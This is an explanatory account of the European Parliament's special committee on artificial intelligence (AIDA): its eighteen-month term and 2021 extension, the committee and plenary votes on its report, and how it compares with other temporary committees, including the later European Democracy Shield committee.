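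AIDA may have helped some of these careers, but membership at least partly reflected an interest its members already had. Voss, for example, had been working on data protection for a decade. The groups tend to send the same specialists to each new digital file, as they did for the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the AI Act in 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*, Voss, Benifei, van Sparrentak and Hahn were all shadow rapporteurs on its AI section, negotiating the text for their groups. Pernando Barrena Arza, one of the two substitutes who had voted against AIDA's final report, was also a shadow rapporteur on that section.

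## How long did the committee sit, and how did it compare with Parliament's other temporary committees?

AIDA sat for eighteen months, from 23 September 2020 to 23 March 2022. Its initial term was twelve months, and Parliament extended it by six months in March 2021 without a vote. Parliament then let the committee lapse. By contrast, two weeks earlier it had created a new committee on foreign interference to succeed the one it had set up alongside AIDA.

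### The limits on a committee's term

Under Rule 207 of the European Parliament (2020), a special committee's twelve-month term runs from its first meeting unless the founding decision sets another start date. The rule doesn't limit how many extensions Parliament can grant or how long each can last.

Committees of inquiry work to a stricter timetable. They also have twelve months from their first meeting, but Parliament may extend this only twice, by three months each time, and they must present their report within that period (European Parliament, 2025). An inquiry can therefore last at most eighteen months, which is how long AIDA sat. The stricter limit makes some sense because an inquiry can request documents and help from national authorities, which have an interest in knowing when it will end.

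### The extension of March 2021

AIDA's original term would have ended on 23 September 2021. The committee asked for six more months before it was halfway through that term. The foreign interference committee (INGE) also asked for six months, and the cancer committee (BECA) for three. The Conference of Presidents approved the requests on 11 February and 4 March.

On 8 March David Sassoli, the President of Parliament, told the plenary about the extensions, which would take effect without a vote unless someone objected within 24 hours. The European Parliament's *Protokoll der Sitzung vom Dienstag 9. März 2021* (2021) records that nobody objected and that Katarina Barley, who was presiding, declared the extensions approved the next day. More than 100 MEPs had voted against AIDA or abstained in June 2020, but none of them objected to extending it.

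Sassoli's reasons were that the committees still had work to do and that the health situation had made it harder, according to the Polish edition of the minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia z poniedziałku 8 marca 2021 r* (2021). Both reasons are plausible, since the committees had worked through the pandemic from their first day. But Sassoli gave the same reasons for all three committees, so they don't explain why BECA needed only half as much extra time as the other two.

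BECA's task may have been easier to finish. It was due to end its work by adopting a position on the Commission's cancer plan, published earlier that year, according to Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021). AIDA had to write a long-term strategy of its own, and its subject changed when the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April, six weeks after the extension. The extension gave AIDA eleven months to examine the bill instead of five. Sassoli did not mention the bill, though MEPs were expecting it that spring.

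The committee used the extra time. MEPs could propose amendments to rapporteur Axel Voss's draft report until 16 December 2021, almost three months after the original term would have ended. This doesn't prove the work needed eighteen months, because a committee that knows in March that it has another year will plan accordingly.

### The final votes

AIDA adopted its report on 22 March 2022, the day before its term expired. In the morning, its members voted remotely on the amendments and adopted all the compromises, which are texts the political groups negotiate to replace their competing amendments. In the afternoon, they adopted the whole report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Only five of the MEPs on the attendance list were there in person, according to the Swedish edition of the minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet tisdagen den 22 mars 2022* (2022).

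The schedule allowed almost no delay, but the result was in little doubt once the groups had agreed on the compromises. The EPP, the S&D, Renew and Greens/EFA all supported the report and together cast 23 of the 33 votes.

The plenary adopted the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, nearly six weeks after AIDA had ceased to exist. The table compares the two votes. The plenary figures come from *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, a page on HowTheyVote, a website that compiles Parliament's roll calls. Each cell lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

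| Group | Committee, 22 March | Plenary, 3 May |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 / 0 / 0 | 155 / 0 / 0 |
| S&D | 6 / 0 / 0 | 132 / 0 / 1 |
| Renew Europe | 5 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 1 / 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 3 / 0 / 0 | 63 / 0 / 2 |
| ID | 0 / 0 / 3 | 22 / 2 / 34 |
| ECR | 0 / 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 / 51 |
| GUE/NGL (by then The Left) | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 26 / 8 |
| Non-attached | 2 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 5 / 6 |

Most groups voted the same way in committee and in plenary. ID was the exception, as its three committee members abstained but 22 of its MEPs voted for the resolution in plenary. The EPP, the S&D and Renew cast 382 votes in favour, enough to pass the text without any other group.

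The Greens had led the opposition to the special committees in 2020, yet 63 of the 65 Greens who voted in May 2022 backed AIDA's report. They may have come to accept the committee, but the vote was on the report's text, which their coordinator had been in a position to negotiate. They could have supported the report and still thought that a standing committee should have written it.

### Whether the report carried out the mandate

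The mandate called for common medium- and long-term EU objectives and the major steps needed to reach them. The resolution includes an "EU Roadmap for AI" up to 2030, with recommendations on regulation, the digital single market, green infrastructure, skills and research, public trust, and surveillance and military uses. AIDA therefore delivered the roadmap, though the roadmap covers objectives better than the steps to reach them.

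Some recommendations had a deadline. MEPs wanted 5G in all urban areas by 2030, for example, and asked the Commission to follow through on its goal of having 75 per cent of European businesses use cloud computing, big data and AI by the same year. Many others were general requests, such as more investment in research, according to Parliament's summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. AIDA could not commit anyone to a timetable, but it could have proposed a more detailed one. In its own report, the committee criticised the member states' AI strategies as vague and lacking "clearly defined objectives", according to Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss’ report adopted in European Parliament committee*.

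In 2020 it was unclear whether the roadmap should cover only AI or all EU digital policy. MEPs eventually called it a roadmap for AI but included 5G, cloud computing and competition law. Renew had argued unsuccessfully for a committee on digital affairs, but the report still covered much of that subject.

The report also departed from the mandate on other countries. Parliament had asked how their approaches could complement the EU's actions, and MEPs called for closer work with like-minded democracies on technical standards. But much of the report's argument was about the EU falling behind. Voss's report put private investment in AI in 2018 at €3.4 billion in the EU, €21 billion in China and €31 billion in the United States.

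### AIDA and the three committees created with it

The four temporary committees that Parliament set up in June 2020 all started work on 23 September. The table compares them, including their number of seats before and after July 2021, when Parliament added one seat to each.

| Committee | Subject | Seats | Chair | Extension | End of term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | Artificial intelligence | 33, then 34 | Dragoș Tudorache (Renew) | Six months | 23 March 2022 |
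| BECA | Cancer | 33, then 34 | Bartosz Arłukowicz (EPP) | Three months | 23 December 2021 |
| INGE | Foreign interference and disinformation | 33, then 34 | Raphaël Glucksmann (S&D) | Six months | 23 March 2022 |
| ANIT (inquiry) | Protection of animals during transport | 30, then 31 | Tilly Metz (Greens/EFA) | Three months, twice | 23 March 2022 at the latest |

Each of the three special committees had a chair from the group that had claimed it in the original deal. BECA had the broadest support when Parliament created it. MEPs passed proposal B9-0188/2020 by 651 votes to 28, with 8 abstentions. This was almost certainly the proposal for BECA, because Parliament's results list it just before the items on foreign interference and AI. About 95 per cent of those voting supported it, compared with 84 per cent for AIDA. One reason may be that BECA threatened the existing work of fewer MEPs,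 whereas several standing committees were already writing reports on AI.

ANIT had less freedom over its timetable. Parliament granted its first extension on 20 January 2021, after only four months of work (European Parliament, 2021), and its second on 27 April (European Parliament, 2021), both times so that the committee could fulfil its mandate properly. By then ANIT had used all its possible extensions, with almost five months of its original term left. AIDA could have asked for more time after its six months but never did.

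AIDA filled all five bureau posts at its first meeting, three of them with women. INGE could fill only two on the same day, with Glucksmann as chair and Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP as first vice-chair, each unopposed. The other posts stayed empty because no women were standing for them and Parliament's rules do not allow an all-male bureau.

INGE filled the three remaining posts by videoconference on 26 October, according to Agence Europe's *Special Committee on Foreign Interference has full set of officers* (2020). The new vice-chairs were Morten Løkkegaard (Renew), Dace Melbārde (ECR) and Włodzimierz Cimoszewicz (S&D). After a month's delay, the bureau had one woman among its five members, enough to satisfy the rule.

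Tilly Metz of the Greens beat Sylvia Limmer of ID by 22 votes to 7 for the chair of ANIT, according to Agence Europe's *Tilly Metz elected Chair of European Parliament Animal Transport Inquiry Committee* (2020). The Greens had received no chair in the February share-out of special committees, so they gained one through the inquiry. The vice-chairs came from the EPP, GUE/NGL, the S&D and Renew, so five groups held posts in ANIT, compared with only the three largest in AIDA.

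### Which subjects got another committee

On 10 March 2022, with AIDA and INGE about to expire, Parliament created three new temporary committees:

- a second special committee on foreign interference, with 33 members;
- a special committee on the lessons of the Covid-19 pandemic, with 38 members;
- a committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware, also with 38 members.

None of them dealt with AI, and Parliament created no other committee to succeed AIDA before the 2024 election.

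Pegasus suited an inquiry committee rather than a special one because there were specific allegations that governments had broken EU law by using the software, as EU Reporter's *Three new committees on Pegasus spyware, foreign interference and COVID-19* described. The pandemic committee had a broader subject, covering health, the economy, democracy and the EU's relations with the rest of the world. MEPs set it up by 642 votes to 10, with 39 abstentions, according to Agence Europe (2022). In October 2022 its chair, Kathleen Van Brempt of the S&D, announced that it would request another three months, as Agence Europe reported.

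Foreign interference was the only one of the four subjects from 2020 to get a new temporary committee of its own. Parliament adopted INGE's report on 9 March, created the second committee the next day, and announced its members on 24 March, a day after INGE's term ended. Parliament could have extended INGE again but instead gave the second committee a new mandate and a new twelve-month term.

Parliament could have done the same for AI, but by March 2022 the need was less obvious. The main task was now to amend the AI Act, which fell to the standing committees leading on the bill. Foreign interference had no single bill of this kind, and Russia had invaded Ukraine two weeks before the vote. These differences probably explain the decision better than any judgement on how well the two committees had worked.

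The subject of cancer also led, though less directly, to a full standing committee on public health, which Parliament first created as a subcommittee in 2023. AI has remained divided among several committees, with a joint group to monitor how the EU carries out the AI Act.

### The European Democracy Shield committee

In December 2024 the new Parliament set up a third special committee on foreign interference, named after the European Democracy Shield, the Commission's plan to protect elections and public debate from manipulation. Members approved it by 441 votes to 178, with 34 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on the European Democracy Shield* (2024). The 68 per cent in favour was well below AIDA's share.

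In other ways it closely resembles AIDA. It has 33 members, and its initial twelve-month term began with its first meeting on 3 February 2025. Its chair, Nathalie Loiseau, is from Renew and its rapporteur, Tomas Tobé, is from the EPP, the same two groups that held these posts in AIDA. Its bureau is slightly more inclusive than AIDA's, since one of the four vice-chairs, Stefano Cavedagna, belongs to the ECR, according to the European Parliament's *European Democracy Shield (EDS)*.

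On 9 September 2025 Parliament extended the committee's term by six months, to 3 August 2026, again without objections, according to Agence Europe's *Mandate of European Parliament’s special committee on ‘European Democracy Shield’ extended* (2025). Agence Europe's *MEPs extend special committee on ‘European Democracy Shield’ for six months* (2026) reported that MEPs approved another six months on 28 April 2026. The committee can therefore sit until 3 February 2027. That is two years in total, six months more than the maximum for a committee of inquiry. The rules set a limit of twelve months, but Parliament has often granted more time.

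The second extension also gave the committee more time than AIDA had to follow up its recommendations. The committee adopted its report on 23 June 2026 by 20 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions, and the plenary was due to consider the text in September, as Magenta (2026) reported for the news site Eunews. That left more than seven months of the committee's term for follow-up, whereas AIDA had one day.

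This committee's work now also includes AI. In March 2026 it was due to hold a hearing on democracy and elections "in the AI era" with the Constitutional Affairs and Civil Liberties committees, according to the European Parliament's *Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield*. The committee covers AI only as far as the technology affects democracy, and it did not take over AIDA's wider economic remit.
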